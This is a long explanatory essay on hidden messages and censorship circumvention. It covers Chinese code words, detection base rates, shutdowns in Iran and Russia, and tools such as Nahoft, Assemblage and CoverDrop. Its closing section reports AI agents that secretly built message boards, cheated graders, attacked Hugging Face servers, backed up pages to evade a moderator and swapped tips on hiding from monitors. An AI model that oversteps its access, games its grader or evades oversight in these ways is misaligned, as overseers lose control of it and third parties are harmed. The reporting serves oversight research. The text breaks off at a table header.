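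Traffic patterns can make a server look suspicious without proving that it is a proxy. A censor can check by connecting to the server and seeing how it responds, which researchers call active probing. If the server works as a proxy, the censor blocks it. Houmansadr and colleagues cite evidence that in 2011 China could use active probing to identify a new private entry point to Tor in less than ten minutes.

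From 2019, China also probed suspected Shadowsocks servers, choosing them by the length and randomness of the first packet. Wu and colleagues found that this system was still running alongside the newer one and now applied the same five rules, plus one about length. Random packets of 200 bytes attracted probes, while packets of 2 or 50 bytes did not. But in more than 99% of tests, the newer system blocked a connection without probing first. The researchers think this was partly because proxy developers had learned to defend their servers against probes.

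A message hidden in a comment on a public website doesn't rely on a special server, so a censor who probes the site will get a real website's normal responses.

### Messages on domestic platforms

When people write to each other on a platform inside the country, the company that runs it can read their messages and filter them by keyword, so the censor doesn't have to infer anything from traffic patterns.

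Users in China respond with coded language. Habib and colleagues report that "airport" means a commercial proxy service on WeChat, the country's main messaging app, where filters often catch "proxy" and "VPN". The name probably comes from the paper aeroplane in the Shadowsocks logo. Another code word is "ladder", for climbing over the Great Firewall, according to Netaskari, a blog about Chinese technology. Many codes rely on homophones. The words for "river crab" sound almost like the official term "harmony", so internet users adopted the crab as a name for censorship. Emoji can also stand for sounds. A bowl of rice and a rabbit, *mi tu* in Chinese, stood for "Me Too". People also post pictures of text to avoid keyword filters, but researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that WeChat can extract text from images and recognise copies of forbidden pictures.

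Platforms and regulators have acted against these codes directly. In July 2022 the social network Weibo announced a crackdown on users who replaced characters with homophones or variants to spread what it considered harmful information. In October 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Education launched a campaign against distorting the sound, form or meaning of words online, inventing jargon, and overusing veiled expressions, terms broad enough to cover many ordinary jokes.

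A public code has to be easy enough for strangers to understand, so censors can learn it too. It gets past a keyword filter only until they add it to the list. Steganography with a secret key doesn't have this weakness, but only people with the key can read the message, so it can't replace a code like "river crab" for reaching the public.

A platform can also destroy hidden messages without detecting them. In *Assemblage*, Jois, Ruiz and Kaptchuk (2026) hid messages in AI-generated images, posted the images on eight platforms, and tried to recover the messages. This worked on six, including Reddit, Telegram and X, but failed on WeChat and Rednote, the two Chinese platforms in the test. They attribute the failures mainly to compression, which many platforms use to make images load faster. WeChat and Rednote may therefore have destroyed the messages unintentionally.

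A censor could do the equivalent to text by rewording every message slightly. Perry and colleagues designed two methods to survive this. One usually recovered at least 90% of the hidden message after changes to as much as 20% of the text, and the other withstood changes to as much as half the text. They expect a censor to limit its rewording, because people who noticed the changes might protest or stop trusting the service. But even light rewording would defeat Meteor.

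### A thousand messages in a billion

Suppose a platform carries a billion messages and 1,000 of them hide something. A detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent messages. It finds 990 hidden messages and raises about a million false alarms, so roughly one flagged message in a thousand is a real find. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem. When hidden messages are this rare, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than finds.

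The censor can reduce false alarms with a second test. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, 980 hidden messages and about 1,000 innocent ones will remain, so about half of the messages still flagged will be innocent.

| | Messages that hide something | Innocent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Total sent | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Remaining after the first test | 990 | about 1,000,000 |
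| Remaining after the second test | 980 | about 1,000 |

The censor can also reduce false alarms by checking fewer messages. If it checks only a million messages from people it already suspects, and 500 of them hide something, the first test alone finds 495 of those and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Wu and colleagues suggest that China limited its firewall rules to certain data centres to reduce false alarms.

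The 99% detection rate is optimistic. Against a perfectly secure method, a detector flags stegotext exactly as often as it flags cover text. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would find about one of the 1,000 hidden messages, and a second test of the same kind would probably miss that message too.

### Whether a censor minds being wrong

A fair court couldn't convict someone on evidence that is wrong 999 times in a thousand, but a censor could still use it to block messages. Deleting all million flagged messages would let 99.9% of the traffic through, and the senders might blame a bad connection. The police could also use the list of flagged messages to help decide whose phone to search, even if it proved nothing about any one person.

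Censors do care about errors to some extent. Wu and colleagues interpret the 26.3% blocking rate as support for an earlier claim that censors put more effort into avoiding false alarms than into catching every proxy. Censors can also tolerate missing some traffic. *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) analysed leaked reports by the Chinese company Geedge Networks on internet traffic in Xinjiang in 2023. About 48,000 users a day connected to Google, which China blocks, but they exchanged an average of only 1.7 megabytes each, too little for most of them to have used it properly. Batke and Edelson estimate that probably fewer than 10% of people in China use a VPN. If so, the censorship keeps most people on domestic services even though some traffic gets through.

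A state can also punish people for having a tool, without proving that they used it. Batke and Edelson write that the authorities in Xinjiang have imposed draconian punishments on people merely for having WhatsApp on their phones. The police then only need to look at the phone, and don't have to detect a hidden message or break encryption. A steganography program would be harder to explain than WhatsApp, which has many innocent uses. A language model alone might attract less attention as more people install one.

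The threat of a search also discourages people from installing the software. Batke and Edelson suspect that fear reduced VPN use in Xinjiang, since the automated censorship there worked much as it did elsewhere in China.

### Collateral damage as a defence

Many circumvention tools depend on making hidden messages hard to block without disrupting ordinary communication. Jois and colleagues give the example of messages hidden in images on a popular image-sharing site. A censor who can't tell which images carry messages has to block the whole site or let them through. The defence is strongest when the service matters to businesses, officials and people with no interest in politics.

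Governments can make blocking less disruptive in advance. Batke and Edelson describe how domestic replacements have made foreign apps less useful in China, so fewer people object when the government blocks them. China also permits approved VPNs because many companies need foreign services. These VPNs let the authorities see which sites a company's staff visit.

An ordinary filter blocks only what the censor has recognised as forbidden, so a new disguise works until someone identifies it. An allowlist blocks everything except approved services, so disguised traffic gets through only if it goes to one of them. A shutdown cuts off the approved services too. Allowlists and shutdowns both do a great deal of collateral damage, and they work as censorship only if the government is willing to accept it.

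Iran's government has accepted more disruption from blocking than most. In June 2025 it cut the country's traffic and connectivity to the global internet by about 90%, according to Filterwatch's *Iran's Stealth Blackout Report* (2025). It gave false answers to domain lookups, allowed only approved protocols, and used deep packet inspection, which examines the content and pattern of traffic in transit. Many circumvention tools stopped working, while domestic services kept running to some extent.

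On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, Iran's government shut down the internet. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by IODA, a Georgia Tech project that measures internet outages, calls this the most severe shutdown in the country's history. According to Prakash's *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026), it cut off an estimated 92 million people and limited their access to phone calls and text messages. After connections began to recover, the government kept a two-tier allowlist, which Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes as a form of digital stratification.

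A second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel launched airstrikes against Iran. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) recorded it as ongoing on day 59, and *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (Amjadi, 2026) put its total length at 88 days. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reported that in late June users still found Instagram and TikTok very hard to reach, even through VPNs.

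By September the authorities had restored international access to its level before the latest restrictions, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*. In the same article, Iran's first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said that filtering was undermining the state's own security because it drove so many people to VPNs. But Iran may tighten its controls again. *Iranian Regime's Parliament Moves to Tighten Internet Controls* (Galestan, 2026), published by an exiled opposition group, cites a report in the Tehran newspaper *Etemad* that a parliamentary committee was reviewing stricter measures in October.

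Russia relies more on regional internet cuts and on "white lists" of approved sites. *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports that the VPN provider Amnezia counted 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026. Some lasted a few hours and others two or three days. They mostly affected mobile internet, while wired connections often kept working. Amnezia has a commercial interest in the subject, but mobile traffic also fell in the first half of 2026, by as much as 40% in some regions, and CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026) blamed constant blocking.

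People have got around the white lists by running VPNs at approved addresses. In August 2026 Russia's digital ministry asked hosting companies to move approved sites to separate blocks of addresses so that it could remove the VPNs hidden among them, according to CNews' *Власти начали зачистку «белых списков», чтобы найти в них спрятанные VPN* (2026). Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that the ministry was also targeting approved sites that carried VPN advertisements.

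Separating the addresses would not stop a message hidden in the wording of a post on an approved site. Allowlists may make hidden text more useful relative to other tools, because they push people onto platforms that the state can read but doesn't want to close. The reader would need access to the same platform, which an editor abroad may not have. When the connection itself goes down, people have to improvise. A man in Russia's Vologda region told Newsweek that he had changed the name of his Wi-Fi network to communicate with his mother.

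## What hidden messages have done for dissidents

Activists and researchers have written software to help people get messages past censors and shutdowns, but most steganography programs have stayed prototypes. The tools that millions of people use hide other information, such as which websites a user visits.

### Nahoft

In September 2021, United for Iran, a human rights group in San Francisco, released the Android app Nahoft, Persian for "hidden". The journalist Mohammad Heydari and the activist Reza Ghazinouri, who had both fled Iran, came up with the idea. They wanted an app that would still work if the government turned off the internet, as it did for a week during the protests of November 2019. Security forces killed at least 304 people and arrested 7,000 in the crackdown on those protests, according to AWRD's *Nahoft*, the app makers' entry for a prize.

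A Nahoft user types up to 1,000 characters of Persian, and the app encrypts them and turns the result into a string of random Persian words. She can send the words through any messaging service. As WIRED (2021) explained, she can also write them in a letter or read them over the phone to another user, who types them into the app to recover the message. The app can hide the message in a photo instead. Two users become contacts by sending each other a short piece of data, so they don't have to agree on a secret in advance.

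Encryption produces bits that look random, and the app has to write them as words. With a list of 4,096 (2¹²) words, it could use one word for every 12 bits of the encrypted message. Without the key, a reader could learn nothing about the message from these words except its approximate length. But the words wouldn't form sentences, so a person could see at a glance that they weren't ordinary prose. Software could detect this within a page by counting common words, since roughly one word in twenty in English prose is "the", while each word on the list would turn up about once in 4,096 words.

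The random words do save a lot of space. With the list above, a message of 50 Persian characters would take about 70 words, not counting the extra data that encryption adds. Fleshman's method, which produces natural-looking text, would need about 1,500 words.

Nahoft's makers chose real words because they expected a censor's software to be less likely to flag them than strings of digits. Before the launch they checked that off-the-shelf scanning tools did not flag the output. But a person who intercepts a page of unrelated words, or hears someone dictating them over the phone, will guess that they are a code, so in this mode Nahoft is closer to disguised encryption than to steganography.

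*Nahoft* had about 4,300 downloads in its first days, and Rights CoLab later put the total at over 20,000. Nobody knows how many of the people who downloaded the app sent a message with it. Rights CoLab credits its offline features with thwarting Iran's efforts to limit internet freedom, but gives no example. In May 2026 the iPhone version's App Store listing showed two ratings, though Apple counts ratings separately for each country.

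A lack of money may be part of why it has stayed small. Ghazinouri explained in Marketplace's *How tech has influenced a year of demonstrations in Iran* (2023) that a grant typically pays for about a year of development. After that, the government changes its tactics and researchers find new security holes in phones, but the organisation has no money for updates. Engineers who already earn a half or a third of a corporate salary often do that work unpaid.

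### Messages in pictures

A photo has more room for hidden data than a page of text. *Chipping Away at Censorship Firewalls with User-Generated Content* (Burnett, Feamster and Vempala, 2010) describes Collage, a system for hiding messages in pictures and posts on public websites. The sender's software splits a message into blocks, adds spare blocks, hides them all in photos, and posts the photos on a site such as Flickr. Sender and receiver share a list of innocent-looking tasks, such as searching Flickr for "vacation" and "beach". The receiver's software carries out the right task, downloads the photos it finds, and reassembles the message. If a censor blocks Flickr, the two can switch to any other site that accepts posts.

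A 23-kilobyte summary of the day's news fitted into nine photos and took about a minute to retrieve. Hiding messages in text worked less well. The researchers needed three Twitter posts to hide a 194-byte message by changing the capitalisation of words, a method they called insecure. They also warned that Collage could not guarantee that messages would get through or that users could plausibly deny sending them. The program that hid data in the photos already had known weaknesses.

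Collage was a prototype, and a 2010 item in Index on Censorship left open whether more people would adopt it. Sixteen years later, Jois and colleagues modelled Assemblage on it, replacing users' own photos with AI-generated images and the weak hiding program with a provably secure one. They wrote that steganography with generative AI had still not moved from academia into practice.

Each Assemblage image holds about 300 to 600 bytes on average. Images made from the same key look alike whatever message they carry, so the receiver's software generates its own version, compares it with new posts on a site, and decodes only those that match. With the best of four image models, 300 random English words fit into six images, including two spares, and a laptop prepared and encoded them in under 90 seconds. Hiding the same message in text at the rate Fleshman achieved would take about 20,000 words.

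Jois and colleagues also preferred images because people rarely post long texts on social media, especially AI-written ones. In a group that often shares AI pictures, the journalist's several hundred words about a wedding would attract more attention than an AI picture of a cat.

Hiding messages in pictures has its own problems. Assemblage failed on WeChat and Rednote, where many Chinese users would need it to work. A new account that posts only AI art could look suspicious, so users would have to build up a history first. Members of the groups might also object to the official attention. The sender and receiver must share a key, which Jois and colleagues suggest a travelling journalist could carry into the country. They ran the trials themselves and deleted the images afterwards, so the results show that the method is feasible, but not that it has helped anyone.

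### Codes for strangers

The public codes that people use on Chinese platforms need no key or special software. In March 2020 Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, suggested in a magazine interview that the authorities had missed a chance to warn people about the coronavirus. Censors quickly deleted the interview from WeChat, but the next day dozens of accounts reposted it in Morse code, braille, emoji, hexadecimal code, and QR codes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Censored coronavirus news shows up again as emoji*. The Taipei Times (2020) reported translations into at least five languages and at least 22 formats, including song sheets and a script from *The Lord of the Rings*.

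A page of oracle bone script is obviously not ordinary chat, but it only had to get past the filters long enough for readers to copy the text. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Evade Social Media Censors to Repost Doctor's Banned Virus Essay* reported that some copies lasted a few minutes, others were still up hours later, and some were hard to decipher. The difficulty of reading them may not have mattered much, since screenshots of the original were also circulating. The South China Morning Post thought the trend had become about getting round the censors as well as sharing the interview.

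Steganography could not have done this. People joined in because they could see others defying the censors, and steganography would have hidden that defiance. But the codes did not protect the people who used them, because WeChat could see which accounts had posted them.

### Hiding among a newspaper's readers

The most convincing evidence that hiding the fact that they are communicating can help people comes from a newspaper app. According to the University of Cambridge, *The Guardian* launched a messaging service for whistleblowers on 9 June 2025, based on CoverDrop, a system the university's researchers had developed.

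Every copy of the *Guardian* app exchanges meaningless encrypted messages with the newspaper. When a source writes to a journalist, the app waits until the next meaningless message is due and sends the real one instead, so someone watching the network sees the same traffic as from any other reader. The app had a million daily users in September 2025, all of whom provide cover. The tools that imitated Skype failed because they had to copy another program's behaviour, whereas the *Guardian* app's decoys are part of its own normal behaviour.

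A message sent through the service can take up to an hour to arrive, so journalists use it for first contact and then often move to a phone call or to Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Signal protects what people write, but an observer may still be able to tell that someone is in touch with a journalist.

*Guardian source messaging tech bringing in ‘much higher quality’ of tips* (Tobitt, 2026) quotes Luke Hoyland, who leads *The Guardian*'s investigations and reporting developer teams, calling the tips "orders of magnitude better" than those from any other platform. He said they had led to many stories, some on the front page. The newspaper would not identify any of the stories, in case that exposed a source. This is a good reason, but outsiders have only *The Guardian*'s word for how well the service works.

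Many of the tips came from the United States and Australia, where reading *The Guardian* is unremarkable. In a country where few people have the app, having it could attract attention. The service also connects sources only with *The Guardian*, so two dissidents can't use it to talk to each other. The newspaper has published the code, but as of March 2026 no other newsroom was known to be using it.

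### Haystack

Haystack was a program meant to give Iranians uncensored internet access after the 2009 protests. Its developers said its traffic was "exceptionally difficult to detect, much less block", according to CBS News' *Anti-Censorship Tool for Iranians Withdrawn, Security Flaws Cited*. It won awards, and in March 2010 Hillary Clinton, then US secretary of state, announced that its developers had received a government licence. But HuffPost reported that when Iranians tried it, it could not get through the country's firewall.

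In September 2010 the security researcher Jacob Appelbaum examined the program and warned that it left clues that could identify its users and show what they had looked at, according to OpenNet Initiative's *Anticensorship Tool Proves Too Good to Be True* (2010). Danny O'Brien, an internet rights advocate, wrote on the blog Oblomovka that the developers believed only a few testers had the program, but Iranians had been passing copies around. He also described watching Appelbaum connect through the program's servers after Austin Heap, one of the founders, had announced that they were off. Heap insisted over the phone that this was impossible.

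O'Brien had urged Heap to get an independent security audit in July 2009, more than a year earlier. O'Brien knew of no evidence that Iran had pursued users of other circumvention tools, so Haystack's flaws may not have led to any arrests. Still, its users had no way of knowing they were exposed. People notice when a proxy stops working because the page doesn't load, but they see no sign that a program has failed to hide them until the police arrive.

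A proof of security covers the method but not every line of the program, so it doesn't remove this risk. Before launch, Nahoft's developers commissioned an audit from the security company Cure53, which found critical weaknesses in how the app hid messages in photos. The developers fixed them, and a second audit found only less serious problems.

### How many people use proxies

Psiphon, a free tool that connects people to the open internet through proxies, has far more users than any of these programs. Psiphon's *To Russians with Love* (2026) reports more than 9.5 million users in Iran on 30 January 2026, over a tenth of the population. Rights CoLab's total for Nahoft downloads since its launch is about 0.2% of that figure. About 200,000 Iranians abroad signed up to run Psiphon relays on spare phones and home connections, and these relays carried nearly half of Psiphon's traffic to Iran.

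The peak came a few days after a two-and-a-half-week shutdown ended. During one of the year's shutdowns, Psiphon's connections from Iran fell from as many as 6 million users a day to fewer than 100,000, according to AFP's report in Gulf Times, *How Iranians are communicating in the face of internet blackout*. Tor use followed a similar pattern. Snowflake Daily Operations (2026), which raises money for a server that many Tor users rely on to get around blocking, recorded a surge in use as the January shutdown ended and a return to earlier levels in February. Proxies need some connection to the outside world, so they are most useful when a government filters the internet without turning it off.

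Psiphon hides its traffic by using "protocols that look like random noise or common web traffic", its data director, Keith McManamen, explained in TechRadar's *Iranians are resilient; they always find ways to speak*. Millions of people therefore depend on it to conceal their use of a proxy. Once connected, they can send encrypted messages of any length through ordinary apps, without first disguising them as innocuous text.

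When the internet connection fails completely, people can still receive information by satellite. Toosheh, another service that AFP described, broadcasts encrypted files through a television channel, and viewers record them on a USB stick. Viewers send nothing over the internet, so censors have no traffic to inspect, but viewers can't reply.

### The right to encrypt

People may have a right to such tools even if few use them. The best-known case for a right to encryption is a 2015 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council by David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression. Kaye argued that people need privacy to form opinions, look for information and speak freely, and that encryption and anonymity provide it online. A government that restricts either must therefore have a clear law and a legitimate aim, and the restriction must be necessary and proportionate.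 General bans fail this test because they affect everyone, but courts may order the decryption of particular people's messages case by case.

The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion about compulsory decryption in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). In 2017 Russia's security service ordered the messaging company Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of six people suspected of terrorism-related activities. Telegram refused, saying it could not do so without weakening encryption for all its users. The court accepted that the duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and receiver can read, risked weakening encryption for everyone. It held that the duty was disproportionate and violated the right to respect for private life and correspondence. Russia had already left the European human rights system, so the judgment matters mainly as a precedent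 for other countries.

In 2022, the United Nations human rights office urged governments to avoid general restrictions on encryption, including criminal penalties for using it and rules that would make people's own devices scan their messages.

### Whether the right covers hidden messages

*Podchasov* concerned messages that everybody knew were encrypted. Steganography also hides the message's existence, so the argument for encryption applies to it only in part.

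Kaye defended anonymity as well as encryption, and noted that encryption leaves identifying data, such as network addresses, exposed. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European court was not persuaded that collecting data about communications in bulk is necessarily less intrusive than collecting their contents. Human rights law therefore already gives some protection to the fact that two people are in contact, which people also protect when they hide a message. The argument for hiding messages is stronger where the law punishes encryption itself. If people have a right to send private messages but the state jails anyone who visibly does so, hiding the messages may be the only way to exercise that right.

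But the reasoning in *Podchasov* depended on Telegram being unable to expose six people without putting all its users at risk. If police test one suspect's posts for hidden messages, they don't weaken anyone else's protection. The judgment therefore supports objections to banning steganography software, or to requiring a weakness in it, more than it supports objections to a targeted search. Scanning everyone's messages for hidden content would be harder to justify, because it would intrude on people nobody suspects.

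Kaye's compromise also works less well for hidden messages. A judge can order a suspect to decrypt a file because investigators can see that the file exists. If a message is well hidden, they have nothing to show the judge. This is a serious drawback in a country with independent courts. It matters much less where judges routinely approve whatever the security services ask for, and the people these tools are meant for often live in such places.

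### Criminals and spies

Some criminals and spies have used the same methods. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, an entry in a catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists Agent Smith, a malicious Android program that disguises its main component as an image file. In 2010 the United States arrested a network of Russian agents who had exchanged messages with Moscow by hiding them in pictures on public websites.

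The Russian case also suggests that keeping such tools from the public would do little to stop spies. The agents' program was not on sale, because their intelligence service had supplied it. FBI agents got into it with a 27-character password they found written on a piece of paper while searching a home. A ban would probably hurt dissidents more than intelligence services, because dissidents need other people to write, test and translate their software, while a well-funded service can write its own. This argument is weaker for ordinary criminals, who also depend on other people's software and would benefit from an easy, well-tested app.

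Defenders of public tools can reply that investigators would still have informants, searches and financial records. But secret police have these methods too, and they work on dissidents. The case of the 27-character password may therefore worry journalists as much as it reassures the FBI.

### Whether more people will need them

A critic can still argue that steganography is a poor use of effort because dissidents have easier options. Haselton made this argument in *Collage, and the Challenge of "Deniability"* when Collage appeared in 2010. He argued that anyone who wanted to receive a short forbidden message could use Gmail over an encrypted connection and look like millions of other Gmail users. He saw no compelling reason to use Collage until governments had blocked every simpler method. He had once written a backup tool in case censors blocked all the public proxies, but they never did,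 because new proxies appeared faster than censors could list them.

Governments have since blocked many of the simpler methods. China blocks Google, including Gmail. Freedom House reports that Iran blocked WhatsApp and Instagram in September 2022, and that a month later its communications ministry threatened to fine or imprison anyone who sold or used an illegal VPN. York (2026) writes in *Digital Hopes, Real Power* that the number of internet shutdowns worldwide hit a record in 2024 and another in 2025. Messages that don't look encrypted will be more useful to dissidents if encryption becomes more dangerous to use.

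So far, people facing censorship have mostly used other proxies. Psiphon gained half a million users in Iran in the first week of January 2026, before the shutdown began. During a shutdown, neither proxies nor messages hidden in online posts can get through, although people may still be able to send Nahoft's words by letter.

The advantage of hidden text is clearest under allowlists like those in Iran and Russia. If allowlists spread, more people will probably need tools for hiding text, though nobody has yet shown that they would use them.

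Counting users can also understate the benefit. CoverDrop can be worthwhile with only a few sources if one of them exposes a serious abuse, and people who hide messages successfully don't appear in any statistics. But people have to download the software from somewhere, and the known figures are small.

Users also have to set these tools up before a crisis. Nahoft must be on both phones before a shutdown starts, and Jois and colleagues suggest that users agree on their keys while tensions are low. Simpler methods still work then, so few people have a reason to prepare.

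## How AI systems have communicated without their operators' knowledge

In the largest known cases of unauthorised communication by AI agents, the agents left readable messages in places where nobody was looking and made little effort to disguise them. They had agreed on nothing in advance, unlike dissidents, who need to agree on a method and a key before they can hide a message. Some agents used a shorthand that outsiders found hard to follow, but none of the published accounts describes steganography.

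### A message board inside OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent tries to break into a piece of software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone, but they all fetched software packages from the same internal store. One agent discovered that it could create folders there whose names the others could see. After deciding that its task was impossible, it asked for help on 8 July by creating a folder named "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA".

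Other agents found the folders and replied. One described the store in its reasoning as "a covert mailbox among agents". According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attacking agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

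METR believes that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even if it ran for a long time. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chances of finishing their tasks, because the results would help the rest. An agent told one of these volunteers to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath".

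Agents had built an earlier board in the same store. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking others for a file it couldn't get. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and begun to leave their own. OpenAI accidentally erased that board in early July when it rebuilt the store after an outage, but the agents had a new one within days.

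### What the agents were after

METR used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 sought information about the program that would grade them, or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group, though many agents elsewhere in the records did. METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

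Many of the agents had already worked out an answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and thought the grader would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so they could have submitted the answer and received full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

Impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also blames its training. It trains some models to delegate work to other agents through an approved tool, and believes that they carried the habit over to situations where they had no such tool. In one of the training runs behind the main model, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious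 cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

There is less evidence that the agents meant to deceive people. METR found that they often reasoned about getting past the grader and automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about evading humans. In one of the clearest cases, an agent described a malicious file as "parser format validation". But no agent told a human what was going on, and METR found only three to six that considered it. A few refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

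The evidence suggests that the agents were trying to pass a test and help others pass it. It doesn't support the idea that 1,200 agents were conspiring against human oversight, though METR says its searches could have missed stronger examples.

### What the investigators could see

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, working from 1.2 million entries on the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model. METR found that the model's analysis was often unreliable and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the team.

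OpenAI also defined the scope of the review and could remove non-public information from the published version. METR says its report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford still thought the terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, pointed out that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access.

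### The German wiki

A second group of agents posted on DseWiki, a public German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents were doing timed research tasks that required them to read the web, but OpenAI had meant to stop them from posting on it. SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts, and Nolan reports more than 15,000 edits. The agents used 3,700 names they had given themselves, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

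The agents mostly left each other answers and links. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates their first posts on DseWiki to 24 May. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ" and posted a notice saying where to find them. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst at the start of July.

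These agents did more to resist human interference than METR found in the other case. Besides the backup copies, they shared tips on hiding their behaviour from human monitors and discussed ways to impersonate moderators. But they posted the tips on a public page and did not try to disguise where they came from. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".

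Four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published the discovery on 4 September. After the Hugging Face attack, they had searched the internet for signs of AI agents, partly by asking another AI model what kinds of site agents might be able to write to. They recovered the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Unlike METR, they didn't need anyone's permission, but they could see only the agents' posts, not their instructions or reasoning, so they inferred the agents' motives from the messages alone.

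*Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that no monitoring system detected the posts. But someone at OpenAI had probably seen them. The researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki that they linked to the company, and inferred that employees had shut the agents down. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks, and that legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one.

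OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report. It described the posts as misalignment similar to what it had already disclosed, and said that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. On 16 September it published its own standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

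OpenAI's agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry teacher's wiki and posted over 100 messages on text-sharing sites in which they worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Steptoe's *The agents that hacked Hugging Face left notes for each other* reports that agents in tests at the UK's AI Security Institute turned a public code repository into a message board, and that most of them were running Anthropic's Mythos 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects agents to create their own ways of communicating more often as they become more capable.

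### Shorthand

METR found many entries on the OpenAI board difficult to interpret without a lot of context, even though they were in plain view. The first call for help meant that an agent had been told to exploit a particular bug in the program PhaseOne, but that nothing else in the program used the bug's output. A "poisoned" agent was one that had already seen its answer by cheating and feared that the grader would disqualify it.

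The agents probably wrote this way to save space, since the board limited the length of each entry. They developed other conventions for practical reasons too. Some set up personal mailboxes when the list of messages became too long. The agents also used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop each other from interfering with shared equipment.

After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted public keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages by 13 July. A signature proves who wrote a message but leaves the text readable. The agents could presumably have encrypted their messages too, but METR's account describes only signing. They signed messages to protect themselves from one another and apparently saw no need to hide the contents from OpenAI.

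Shorthand can also make agents easier to find. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases found in the wiki data. He belongs to a group of volunteers who say they have found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of this is unconfirmed, and most of the new sites have not been linked to a company.

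### Whether agents can hide messages in ordinary text

In their 2024 paper on secret collusion, Motwani and colleagues found that the language models of the time had limited ability to hide messages, although GPT-4 was clearly better than earlier models. Those results are now mainly of historical interest. Research from 2026 finds that the main barrier for the most capable agents is agreeing on a scheme rather than carrying one out.

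Within days, the July agents had agreed on common formats for questions, replies, files and signatures. They did this in messages that anyone with access to the store could read, and an agreement to start hiding messages would have been just as visible. An overseer who kept a full log and read it promptly would have had a chance to intervene before the agents began hiding messages.

Agents might not need to negotiate a way to hide messages, however. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many of its agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests that new agents may have already known where to look from training. If training can teach that, it could perhaps also teach copies of a model a common way to hide and read messages, and no log would show them agreeing on it. None of the incident reports contains evidence that this has happened.

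Hiding messages would also have made it harder for the agents to recruit strangers. The July board grew because agents came across it and understood it at once. Users of Chinese social media face the same trade-off when they use code words like "river crab".

### Would reading the messages have been enough?

Some people conclude from these incidents that AI companies need better logs and closer attention more than they need tests for hidden messages. The record strongly supports this for the cases we know about. Several people saw the messages, or their effects, before the attack on Hugging Face:

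| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
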